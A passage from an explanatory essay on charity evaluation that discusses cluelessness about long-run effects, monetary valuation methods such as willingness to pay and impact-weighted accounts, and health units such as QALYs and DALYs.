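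They also accept that people should adjust a prediction when they know something the data don't include. The deworming study offers two small tests of such judgement. The researchers wrongly forecast that the gap between age groups would mostly close. GiveWell judged better when it thought the 15-year effect on consumption, about 0.30 on the logarithmic scale and based on a sixth of the sample, was surprisingly large. It helped pay for the next round, which used the whole sample and found an effect of 0.09.

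## Long-run effects that cannot be foreseen

Evaluators can follow people for twenty years or predict their later earnings from early results, but some of a charity's effects last far longer and reach people it never served. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) prevents the death of a two-year-old in the DRC. The child will probably grow up, work, vote, eat meat and have children who do the same. GiveWell's estimate includes the child's survival and some later income but leaves out most of the other effects, and people disagree about whether those effects are good or bad.

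### What follows when a child survives

A surviving child adds one person to the population, but parents who expect their children to live often choose to have fewer. In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, a review commissioned by GiveWell, Roodman (2020) concluded that saving lives hardly changes population growth where couples limit the size of their families. Where they mostly don't, as in Niger and Mali, each averted death seems to prevent only a third to a half of a birth. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) lists four studies in which the fall in births offsets the fall in deaths and three in which it does so only partly. The studies use such different methods that they are hard to weigh against each other.

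Even if researchers agreed on the size of this effect, they would still disagree about its value. More people put more strain on land, wildlife and public services. But larger populations have produced more inventions, and some philosophers think an extra life worth living is good in itself.

The effects on economic growth and politics are also uncertain. Mogensen cites evidence that controlling malaria speeds up growth, and other evidence that casts doubt on this. The writer Emily Clough has argued that when outsiders pay for health care, governments may provide less of it and citizens may stop demanding it. But healthier citizens may be better able to organise.

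Saving human lives also affects animals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) assumes that a person eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime and about ten times as many fish, though the figures for a Congolese child are probably much lower. The essay imagines someone trying to work out whether safer seat belts do good. They prevent injuries, but the survivors eat more meat, which is bad for animals. Safer cars also lead to more driving and more car parks, which leave less room for wild animals, and that could be good if those animals' lives are mostly suffering. More driving also worsens climate change. The verdict changes with each added effect, so an evaluator's answer depends on where they stop.

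### The argument from unforeseen effects

These disputes lead to a general argument against ranking organisations by their measured effects:

1. An organisation's impact includes all its effects, however late or indirect.
2. The unforeseen effects are probably larger in total than the measured ones.
3. No evidence settles whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad on balance.
4. Therefore, measured effects do not tell us which organisation does more good.

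Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for having no good grounds for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. James Lenman made the best-known version of the cluelessness argument in 2000, against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the steps. Many acts affect which people are later born, and those people's lives affect the rest of history, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that if consequentialism were true, we could hardly tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can tell, he concluded, consequentialism must be false.

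Mogensen illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger. According to a priest, Max Tremmel, Kühberger as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Donors can't avoid the problem by rejecting consequentialism. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and a claim that one charity does more good than another is entirely about consequences.

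### Limiting what an estimate covers

An evaluator could reply that the estimate was never meant to cover every effect. GiveWell's figure of one death averted for roughly every $4,100 could be correct whatever happens to the Congolese population in 2300. GiveWell has also widened what it counts. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) noted that its 2012 analysis of AMF counted little except deaths of children under five. The 2020 version added non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment, as well as harms such as mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. Greaves welcomed the additions but thought they barely moved the boundary between known and unknown effects.

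Narrowing the claim makes the estimate defensible, but not the recommendation that donors draw from it. A donor who wants to do the most good needs to know the total impact, or have a reason to think the omitted effects would not change the ranking of organisations.

The MIT handout discusses a narrower idea of consequences, in which other people's free choices break the causal chain. On this view, a war started by the saved child's grandson is not an effect of the net. But parents also choose whether to hang the net over the bed, so a strict version of this rule would also exclude most of AMF's benefits.

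Giving less weight to later effects just because they are later does not help much either. Greaves asks us to imagine a button that would set off a nuclear explosion in 2,000 years and kill millions of people. Pressing it seems clearly wrong. Yet with a discount rate of only 1% a year, 440 million deaths then would count for about as much as one death today.

### Whether the effects fade

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon become too small to matter. Greaves replies that the effects of even trivial acts don't fade like this. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do then differs from what would have happened.

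This shows that actual effects don't fade, but a donor choosing between charities has to rely on expected effects, which might fade. Suppose averting one death leads parents to have half a child fewer on average, so that the saved child's generation is larger by half a person. If everyone lives 60 years and each later generation is also larger by half a person, the next 100 generations contain 3,000 extra years of life. If the difference halves with every generation, they contain only 30, less than the 60 years the child gained. No study could follow families long enough to show which scenario is closer to the truth.

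Human extinction is one effect that could not fade. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. By that estimate, a charity that saves one life does net harm if it raises the risk by more than one in ten quadrillion, a change too small for anyone to detect. The conclusion depends on counting the loss of possible future people as comparable to the deaths of existing people, which many reject.

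### Whether unknown effects cancel out

In practice, the unknown good and bad effects of an act will almost never balance, even roughly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. With more effects, it tends to be further away.

The *expected* total is still zero, because a gain of 80 is as likely as a loss of 80. Greaves argues that this is enough to guide a decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel, so the decision can rest on the foreseeable benefit of helping her. Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness and considers them harmless.

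Lenman would object that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has one colour, you might give "red" a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not. If you list ten possible colours, you would give it a tenth. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Doctors and statisticians rely on something like the principle whenever they start from a neutral assumption and update it with test results.

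Greaves uses the term "complex" cluelessness for cases like bed nets, where there are specific reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of saving children tend to be good, specific reasons to think they tend to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. The arguments that the world is overpopulated are not symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so they may not cancel out. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, a possible gain of 1,000 and a possible loss of 900 would give an expected gain of 50, which could easily exceed the measured benefit.

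The distinction is useful, though *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that it fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Greaves also raises a difficulty for the analysis. Choosing a career, having children and going to war all involve strong reasons of different kinds on both sides, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Either donors worry too much, or something other than this conflict of reasons explains their discomfort.

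### Economic growth as a guide

Some evaluators think history is a good enough guide to whether the unknown effects are likely to be good or bad. In 2013, GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* argued that economic development and "general human empowerment" are likely to do much more good than harm. GiveWell reasoned that people who receive help become better able to help others, and that these indirect benefits, or flow-through effects, could exceed the direct ones. Its evidence was that life has improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution and that richer countries do better on most of them. GiveWell acknowledged that growth could worsen climate change or the risk of nuclear war, but guessed that faster growth would now be safer than slower growth. It admitted it had done little research on the question.

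In the comments, Toby Ord pointed out that wealth and wellbeing can rise together without one causing the other, and that aid has a poor record of producing growth. He added that even if the indirect effects are good, they might be small.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, argued that long-run effects might not change how charities rank. Suppose a charity's direct benefit is D and its later effects are worth k times as much, for a total of D(1 + k). If k is the same for every charity and greater than −1, the charity with the largest direct benefit still ranks first. This argument is helpful for comparing two charities that do similar work in similar places. But if k is the same for every charity and below −1, the order reverses, and the charity that saves the most children does the most harm. If k differs between charities, the order can also change. For example, a charity with D = 100 and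 k = 1 has a total of 200, which is less than the total of 250 for a charity with D = 50 and k = 4.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, answered Beckstead with an example in which indirect effects do change the ranking. Work on problem X has a 10% chance of solving it and saving 1,000 lives, while work on problem Y has a 0.1% chance of solving it and saving a million. Counting only direct effects, work on X would save an expected 100 lives and work on Y an expected 1,000. But each person saved has a 1% chance of trying to solve the remaining problem, with the same odds of success. Solving X would therefore lead about ten people to attempt Y, with about a 1% chance that one of them succeeds.

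Karnofsky concluded that X is about ten times better than Y, but he overlooked the 90% chance that work on X fails. Including that chance, the indirect benefit of X is 10% × 1% × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. Adding the direct benefit of about 100 lives makes X worth about 1,100 lives, only slightly more than Y. The example still shows that indirect effects can erase a tenfold gap in direct benefits. Beckstead thought the example applied only where success is all-or-nothing and would change the world.

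Others doubt that growth is the right guide. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay leaves growth and technology off its list of things that are good in most scenarios, because faster technological progress might be dangerous. It instead recommends cooperation, better institutions and careful thinking about ethics. These seem safer to promote, but it is hard to measure how much a donation advances them.

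More research might help. In a recorded call, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), one participant urged GiveWell to study how lower infant mortality would change a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years, instead of refining its estimate of deaths averted. Karnofsky agreed that the question was very important but expected the answers to be guesswork that GiveWell would not trust enough to act on. That is a sensible reason to spend researchers' time elsewhere, but it does not answer the argument.

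### Making bolder estimates

In the 2020 talk, Greaves considered estimating every effect until the end of time. For malaria nets, *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* proposes assigning a probability to each step, such as whether a short-run change in fertility affects fertility in the long run.

Calculating an expected value always gives an answer, but often an arbitrary one. Suppose saving a child is worth 1 unit directly, and the later effects are worth either +100 or −100. If the chance that they are good is 55%, the expected total is 1 + 55 − 45 = 11. If it is 45%, the expected total is −9. A donor would have little basis for choosing between these probabilities, yet they lead to opposite decisions. Greaves adds that one donor might pay to increase the population while another pays to reduce it, when both would have done better to agree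 on something else.

A reader of the talk suggested hedging by giving to both AMF and a family planning charity, so that their effects on population roughly offset each other. The reader had no similar remedy for the effects on economic growth.

### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who can't defend any single probability could use a range instead. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. He tests the combination on a choice between AMF and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish.

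Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give a version with numbers. One child gains 10 units if the donor chooses AMF, and another gains 1 unit if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish. Future people lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if the resources last. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor chooses AMF.

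| Choice | Chance that resources run out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Wish | 30% | 1 − 30 + 35 = 6 |
| AMF, lowest chance | 30% | 10 − 30 + 35 = 15 |
| AMF, highest chance | 80% | 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 |

AMF is better if the chance is below 36% and worse if it is higher, so the maximality rule permits either donation. If the range ran only from 30% to 35%, the rule would require AMF. Mogensen can't prove that a reasonable range must be wide enough to permit either donation, and relies on the intuition that our ignorance is very deep.

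This approach rules out very little, and can even permit someone to pass up a certain gain. Suppose one bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if the event's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet might lose money on average, so someone who judges them one at a time may decline both. Mogensen discusses other rules but finds faults in those too. Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual recommendations of effective altruists are correct, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

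### Working on the far future directly

If most of a donation's value lies in the far future, donors could choose work meant to improve the far future. Greaves tentatively favours this response and gives the examples of reducing the risk of human extinction and improving long-lasting political institutions. Donors might have at least some idea whether such work does good in the long run, which they don't have for bed nets.

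But Mogensen notes that there is no good evidence that projects meant to help the future achieve their ultimate aims, and little prospect of getting any. One reader of Greaves's talk said they often couldn't tell these projects apart from PlayPumps, except that people eventually found out that the pumps had failed. Kollin and colleagues cite ways such work could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help somebody make a biological weapon. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that no plausible amount of uncertainty defeats the case for this kind of work. Kollin and colleagues consider that overconfident, and their examples suggest that donors face much the same problem here as with bed nets.

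### Setting aside the unknown effects

Many people feel that donors should act on the effects they understand. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a rule they call bracketing. In their example, nobody can say which donation is better for people in the future, so the donor leaves those people out of the comparison. The remaining gains are 10 from AMF and 1 from Make-A-Wish, so the donor should choose AMF.

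The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, sets aside each person for whom the better option is unclear. This can favour an option that is certain to produce less in total. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit, and gives 10 to Ben if it rains or to Carl if it doesn't. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Carl if it rains or to Ben if it doesn't. If nobody has any idea how likely rain is, it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Carl. The rule therefore sets both aside and favours A because A is better for Ann, although B is certain to produce 20 units and A only 11.

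Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which is based on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people together, so the rule selects B. A more recent essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends the simpler version.

Both versions can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because they set aside different people in different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues add a rule for sequences of choices that stops such rankings from leading a donor step by step to a worse result. It is also unclear how to apply bracketing to people who will exist only if the donor makes a particular choice. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of individuals, but the verdict may then depend on the choice of regions.

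The biggest drawback of bracketing is that donors must ignore effects they believe could outweigh everything else. Greaves compares ignoring what we can't estimate to looking only under the lamppost because the rest of the street is dark. Still, bracketing is the only one of these four responses that clearly favours AMF over Make-A-Wish in the example without relying on a guess about the far future.

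Bracketing would not simply restore GiveWell's ranking, however, because it removes effects only when their direction is unclear, not whenever an evaluator has chosen to leave them out. If a saved child will predictably eat chickens from factory farms, and those chickens' lives are clearly bad, the donor has to count the harm to them.

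## Money as the common unit

Even an evaluator who knew all of an organisation's effects would have to weigh deaths against incomes and clean rivers. Governments and companies usually do this by converting everything into money, because they already count their costs in it. But nobody sells clean air or a lower risk of cancer, so economists have to estimate what such things are worth to the people who gain or lose them.

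### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, define it by indifference. Someone with income a and health b is willing to pay w for an improvement z in health if these two situations are equally good for them:

(a − w, b + z) and (a, b)

If a change makes the person worse off, w is negative, and its size is the least compensation they would accept. In standard benefit–cost analysis, analysts add up w for everyone a project affects and recommend the project if the total is positive.

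Researchers can infer how much people would pay for something from the choices they make. If two flats differ only in that one lies under a flight path and rents for $100 a month less, tenants value quiet at about $100 a month. This evidence comes from real spending, but flats usually differ in other ways too, and tenants may not know how loud the planes are. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay. Surveys can cover things that don't affect market prices, such as the survival of a remote forest, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they state.

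The same methods put a price on the risk of death. Suppose people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year:

Value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $700 ÷ (1/10,000) = $7 million

If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the payments would total $7 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The $7 million is called the value of a statistical life, "statistical" because nobody knows whose life would be saved. Researchers can also estimate this value from wages. If a job that carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death pays $700 a year more than a safer one, workers are accepting that risk at a rate of $7 million per death, provided they know about it and could have taken the safer job.

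Few people could raise $7 million to escape certain death, and Fleurbaey and Hammitt note that perhaps no sum would compensate someone for a large increase in risk. The figure therefore suits small risks spread over many people, such as air pollution. It also depends heavily on how rich those people are. A regulator using the $7 million figure would approve a rule costing $5 million per death prevented, over a thousand times what GiveWell expects to spend per death averted in the DRC.

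### From tonnes to dollars in a company's accounts

The main attempt to apply such prices to whole companies is the Impact-Weighted Accounts project, which George Serafeim led at Harvard Business School from 2019 to 2022. It was meant to put a company's effects on workers, customers and the environment into its accounts in dollars. Zochowski and Daulton (2023), in *Monetary Impact Accounts*, explain that executives and investors often can't tell whether a figure in a specialist unit is large or small, let alone compare it with profit.

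An accountant starts with a physical quantity, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers trace how one unit of it affects people's wellbeing and estimate what that effect is worth. The result is a "value factor", and the rest is multiplication:

Entry in the accounts = physical quantity × value factor

The International Foundation for Valuing Impacts' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Topic Methodology* (2024) sets the cost of emissions at $236 per tonne for 2023. This figure estimates the social cost of carbon, which is all the future damage from one more tonne, including damage to health, harvests and buildings, discounted to the present. A company responsible for 10,000 tonnes records a cost of $2.36 million. For water, the accountant multiplies cubic metres by a factor for the country. For lost work, the accountant multiplies days by the daily wage.

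The Japan Times (2020) reports that Serafeim's team at Harvard credited the chipmaker Intel with $6.9 billion in 2018 for paying its employees well and boosting local economies. The team deducted $3.1 billion for a shortage of women, difficulty in advancing careers and too little attention to workers' health, leaving a net credit of $3.8 billion. In *Measuring Employment Impact*, Serafeim (2021) applied the employment method to eight leading companies and found impacts worth between 59% and 80% of the salaries they paid.

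Several organisations have since taken up the method. The International Foundation for Valuing Impacts grew out of the Harvard project in 2022 and developed standards with the Value Balancing Alliance, an association of companies. At the end of 2025, the foundation merged into the Capitals Coalition, a network of organisations that promotes such valuation, according to the Coalition's *Impact Valuation*. A new Impact Value Standards Board, chaired by Serafeim, now sets the standards. The Coalition's *Impact Value Standards Board* describes a database of value factors for 218 countries and more than 150 impacts, based on both finished and provisional methods.

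The work on wages is going slowly. The June minutes of the Impact Value Standards Board (2026) record a technical review of its draft method with an outside expert, Daniel Fujiwara. The review concluded that the part on pay needed more work and that the part on living wages had fundamental problems and was not fit to publish as it stood. About 80% of the votes favoured accepting these conclusions, although several members worried about losing a measure that companies with global supply chains often use. At the same meeting the board unanimously approved a draft method for waste, which has since gone out for public comment. Companies therefore still lack a settled method for pay, which contributed to Intel's large credit, although they have one for carbon.

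### A footprint rather than a difference

These accounts mostly record what happens in and around a company, not how the world would differ without it. Consider an engineer who earns $150,000 at Intel and could have earned $140,000 at another chipmaker. If the accountant credits Intel with 70% of the salary, the entry is $105,000, but Intel has raised the engineer's pay by only $10,000. Intel's counterfactual impact could be larger if the other chipmaker then hired someone who would otherwise have been out of work, but the accountant would have to find out whether that happened.

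The carbon method applies a counterfactual only to the tonne, comparing a world with one more tonne of emissions to a world without it. It leaves out "avoided emissions", the reductions that a company's products make possible elsewhere. Suppose a firm emits 10,000 tonnes while making insulation that cuts its customers' emissions by 100,000 tonnes. Its accounts show a cost of $2.36 million. If nobody else would have supplied the insulation, the firm's counterfactual impact is a reduction of 90,000 tonnes, worth about $21 million. If a rival would have sold the same insulation and emitted as much in making it, the impact is zero.

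It makes sense to leave out avoided emissions because a company that claimed them would have to estimate what emissions would have been without its products. It would profit from a high estimate, much as forest carbon projects profited from forecasting heavy deforestation. A footprint is harder to distort in this way, and it shows a company where its emissions are.

The figures can't be added up across companies, however. The method assigns each company full responsibility for emissions by its suppliers and customers, and allows companies in the same chain to count the same tonne. If an oil producer, an aircraft maker and an airline all report the same tonne from one flight, an investor who adds their accounts together will count $708 of damage when the tonne caused $236.

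### Social return on investment

Charities and social enterprises have an older method, social return on investment (SROI). Jed Emerson and colleagues at the Roberts Enterprise Development Fund promoted it more than two decades ago. It expresses the result as a ratio:

SROI = present value of social benefits ÷ amount invested

Suppose a charity spends $100,000 on training, and 50 trainees find jobs worth $8,000 to each of them. The benefits total $400,000, so the ratio of benefits to spending is 4. Practitioners of social return on investment (SROI) also subtract "deadweight", the part that would have happened anyway. If 20 of the trainees would have found similar jobs without the course, the benefits fall to $240,000 and the ratio to 2.4. This adjustment brings SROI closer to counterfactual impact than a corporate footprint is, although someone still has to estimate how many trainees would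 have found similar jobs anyway.

The two methods also set monetary values differently. Impact accounts use standard factors, while Social Value International, the network that oversees SROI, tells practitioners to involve the people affected and value outcomes from their point of view. This takes into account what trainees think a job is worth, but two charities with identical results can report different ratios because they asked different people. Sara Olsen, commenting in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, recalls that the network once almost required a monetary value and now treats money as one of several ways to weigh outcomes.

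### Objections to pricing a company's impact

Andrew King, who has studied companies' environmental performance, and Kenneth Pucker, a former chief operating officer of Timberland, criticised impact accounting in a 2021 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They point out that financial accountants mostly record prices somebody has paid, whereas impact accountants have to estimate almost every price. To value what customers gain, for example, the Harvard team assumed that basic goods do more good than luxuries, and it classed all air travel as a luxury. But one plane may carry a person going to look after a sick relative as well as a family on holiday. An airline that improved its score by dropping holiday flights to Puerto Rico would also hurt the island's economy.

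King and Pucker also worry that experts would take over decisions about value that people now make for themselves, and that companies could use the accounts to fend off regulation.

Robert Zochowski, Katie Panella and Ben Carpenter defended the project in the Stanford Social Innovation Review the following year. They replied that nobody should judge an airline by a single line of its accounts. They wanted agreement on a range of acceptable values for each impact, which they call "bounded flexibility". They also argued that people make choices affecting priceless things every day, whether or not anyone states a price, and that regulators can't set a carbon tax at the true social cost without estimating that cost. On this view, a company that leaves pollution out of its accounts is treating it as free, so an imperfect price is better than zero.

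The range of acceptable values could be very wide. King and Pucker list prices for a tonne of carbon dioxide of $1 to $7 under the first Trump administration, $42 under Obama and $100 from the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, all far below the later $236. Estimates differ partly because they use different discount rates. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but less than $8 at 5%.

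Paul Brest and Colleen Honigsberg answered that these disagreements don't matter for comparing companies' emissions, since the cleaner company comes out ahead at any price. That is true as long as only carbon is counted. Suppose company A emits 100,000 tonnes and is credited with $10 million for its jobs, while company B emits 20,000 tonnes and gets no credit. At $236 a tonne, A's total is −$13.6 million and B's is −$4.7 million, so B looks better. At $42, A's total is +$5.8 million and B's is −$0.8 million, so A looks better.

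If the true harm is h, an estimated price p is closer to it than zero is whenever p lies between 0 and 2h. Even a poor estimate will often fall in that range, so those who defend using rough prices instead of zero are probably right about most single entries. But a manager choosing between two places relies on the difference between two prices, and that difference can be badly wrong even if each price is closer to the truth than zero.

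King, Pucker and Jesse Colman report in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the International Foundation for Valuing Impacts put the harm from consuming a cubic metre of groundwater at $3.25 in Sweden and $0.13 in Mauritania. Sweden's figure is 25 times as high, although water is plentiful there and extremely scarce in Mauritania. The method values water at the market price of what people would otherwise have produced with it, and the crops that Mauritanians grow to feed themselves sell for very little.

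The same thing happens with work. King and colleagues compare employees who earn as much as local maths teachers, about $57,600 a year in Sweden and $5,000 in Mauritania. For two identical factories, with 240 working days in a year, the accounts would be:

| Harm in one year | Sweden | Mauritania |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide | $2,360,000 | $2,360,000 |
| 1 million cubic metres of groundwater | $3,250,000 | $130,000 |
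| 1,000 lost working days | $240,000 | $21,000 |
| Total | $5,850,000 | $2,511,000 |

The foundation's prices could make a decision worse even if both are closer to the truth than a price of zero. This would be the case if the true harm per cubic metre were $2 in Sweden and $4 in Mauritania. Suppose a factory costs $1 more to run in Mauritania for each cubic metre of water it uses. A company that ignores water will build in Sweden and do $2 of harm per cubic metre. A company that uses the foundation's prices will think it can avoid $3.12 of harm per cubic metre for $1, so it will build in Mauritania and do $4 of harm.

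Adjusting for the cost of living doesn't solve the problem, since it would still value the Swedish employee's work at about three times the Mauritanian's. King and colleagues suggest using impact accounts only for comparisons under the same government, or for global effects such as greenhouse gas emissions, which seems sensible. The Capitals Coalition has since added factors from a final version of the water method to its database, so the gap between Sweden and Mauritania may have changed. But any method that relies on local prices will tend to produce such gaps.

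### Why the rich count for more

Willingness to pay has a similar bias, because it depends on ability to pay. Suppose a city can clean the air in one of two districts. The richer district has 100 households with incomes of $100,000, each willing to pay $1,000. The poorer one has 300 households with incomes of $20,000, each willing to pay $200. The totals are $100,000 and $60,000, so benefit–cost analysis favours the richer district, even though the poorer district has three times as many households and each would give up the same share of its income, 1%.

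Distributional weights correct for this by multiplying each person's dollars by:

Weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η, the Greek letter eta, represents how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If η is 0, everyone's dollars count equally. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, so doubling anyone's income is equally valuable. GiveWell makes the same assumption when it gives every year of doubled consumption a value of 1. With a reference income of $50,000, the two districts compare as follows:

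| η | Weight, richer district | Weight, poorer district | Total, richer district | Total, poorer district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.25 | $25,000 | $375,000 |

The poorer district ranks higher once η is above about 0.3. Choosing 1 or 2 for η doesn't affect the ranking here, but it would if cleaning the poorer district's air cost, say, four times as much.

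Income weights also affect the value of a statistical life. Suppose someone earning $70,000 would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and someone earning $7,000 would pay $70. The values of their statistical lives are then $7 million and $700,000. With η at 1 and a reference income of $70,000, the poorer person's weight is 10, which raises the second value to $7 million. An agency that already uses $7 million for everyone has in effect applied this weight, so applying it again would count poverty twice.

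### The case for and against weights

The usual argument for weights is that $100 matters more to a poor family than to a rich one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt add that unweighted totals can give contradictory results. Suppose Ann has an income of $20,000 and a health score of 2, Bob has $60,000 and a score of 1, and each judges their life by income times health. Ann's life scores 40,000 and Bob's 60,000. Ann would pay up to $20,000 to swap places, since $40,000 with a health score of 1 is as good as her present life. Bob would accept the swap for $10,000, since $30,000 with a score of 2 is as good as his. Subtracting his $10,000 from her $20,000 leaves a net gain of $10,000, so the swap counts as an improvement. Once they have swapped, Bob is where Ann was, so swapping back also counts as an improvement.

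Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that such cycles can also occur when the unit is years of life instead of money. Giving each person a fixed weight doesn't prevent them, because the weights have to change as people's circumstances change.

Opponents reply that governments should help the poor through taxes and benefits and choose projects by their total value. If the city cleaned the richer district's air and taxed its households $70,000 to pay the poorer district, the richer district would gain $30,000 and the poorer one $70,000. Both would be better off than if the city had cleaned the poorer district's air. Fleurbaey and Hammitt accept that unweighted totals make sense if the government already redistributes money as well as it can, though they note complications when taxes discourage work.

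This argument is strong in a country with a working tax system, but only if somebody makes the transfer. It is much weaker for a company choosing between Sweden and Mauritania or a donor choosing between countries, because no government taxes Swedes to compensate Mauritanians. Weighting is also difficult in practice, because an analyst has to choose η, on which experts disagree, and work out the incomes of everyone who gains or pays. If a rule raises the price of electricity, the weighted cost depends on how much of the increase falls on poor households.

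### What US regulators do now

American regulators had official guidance on such weights for little more than a year. The guidance was in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, notes that the revision of November 2023 kept the draft's recommendations on distributional weighting. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's peer reviewers, recounts that the government rescinded the revised circular in January 2025. After the rescission, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, examined the modelling and data problems that agencies would face in using the guidance. In Britain, Fleurbaey and Hammitt cite the Treasury's *Green Book* as official guidance that includes weights.

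Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would drop its longstanding practice of estimating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. Outside researchers still make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that removing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution, in addition to the damage to the climate.

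Officials who don't state a price for preventing a death still trade money against lives. If they reject a limit that would cost industry $500 million and prevent 100 deaths, they have decided that preventing a death is not worth $5 million. The public will find that decision harder to see if the price isn't stated.

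## Years of healthy or satisfied life as the common unit

Health services have long compared treatments by counting years of life, giving a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. A rich patient's year counts for no more than a poor patient's, so this unit avoids one of the main objections to pricing everything in money. Economists and philosophers have since tried to extend it to income as well as health, or to everything that makes a life go well.

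### How QALYs and DALYs work

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. States that people consider worse than death have negative weights. Cookson, Cotton-Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Years of Good Life Based on Income and Health*, cite a set of weights for England in which the worst state has a weight of −0.281.

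Researchers find the weights by asking people to make trade-offs. In a standard gamble, someone imagines choosing between living with a condition and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. The weight is the value of p at which they find the two options equally good. In a time trade-off, someone who thinks ten years with the condition are as good as seven healthy years gives the condition a weight of 0.7.

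The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts health lost instead of health gained:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the condition × disability weight)

Disability weights range from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. The usual weights come from surveys in which members of the public judge short descriptions of illnesses.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a condition with a QALY weight of 0.7, and so a disability weight of 0.3. Without treatment she will die at 70. Treatment would cure her and let her live to 72.

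QALYs gained = (12 × 1) − (10 × 0.7) = 5

Counting DALYs requires a reference age to which people could live, say 88. Without treatment, the patient loses 18 years to early death and 10 × 0.3 = 3 to illness, or 21 DALYs. With treatment she loses 16, so the treatment averts 5. This matches the QALY answer only because the disability weight, 0.3, is 1 minus the quality weight, 0.7. In practice the two weights come from different surveys and often don't sum to 1.

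### Who should judge how bad an illness is

Neither unit covers benefits outside health, such as escaping poverty, discrimination or loneliness. The weights are also open to dispute, because they come largely from people who are imagining an illness rather than living with it. Happier Lives Institute's *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?* (2022) argues that people predict their own and others' feelings badly, and that the public underestimates how bad depression is. People can also overestimate how bad a condition is. Someone who imagines losing the use of their legs may think mostly about the loss and overlook how far people adjust to it.

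These differences can change which programmes look best. If the public gives a year of depression a disability weight of 0.2 and patients give it 0.4, a therapy does twice as much good by the patients' weights. But patients aren't always better judges than the public. Someone who has learned to expect little from life may rate their health highly and still accept a serious risk of death for a cure.

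### The standardised life-year

Canning (2007), in *Valuing Lives Equally and Welfare Economics*, proposes using life-years to value everything, including income. The argument starts from two axioms:

- Society prefers any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Society values lives lived at a "standard" level of health and income equally.

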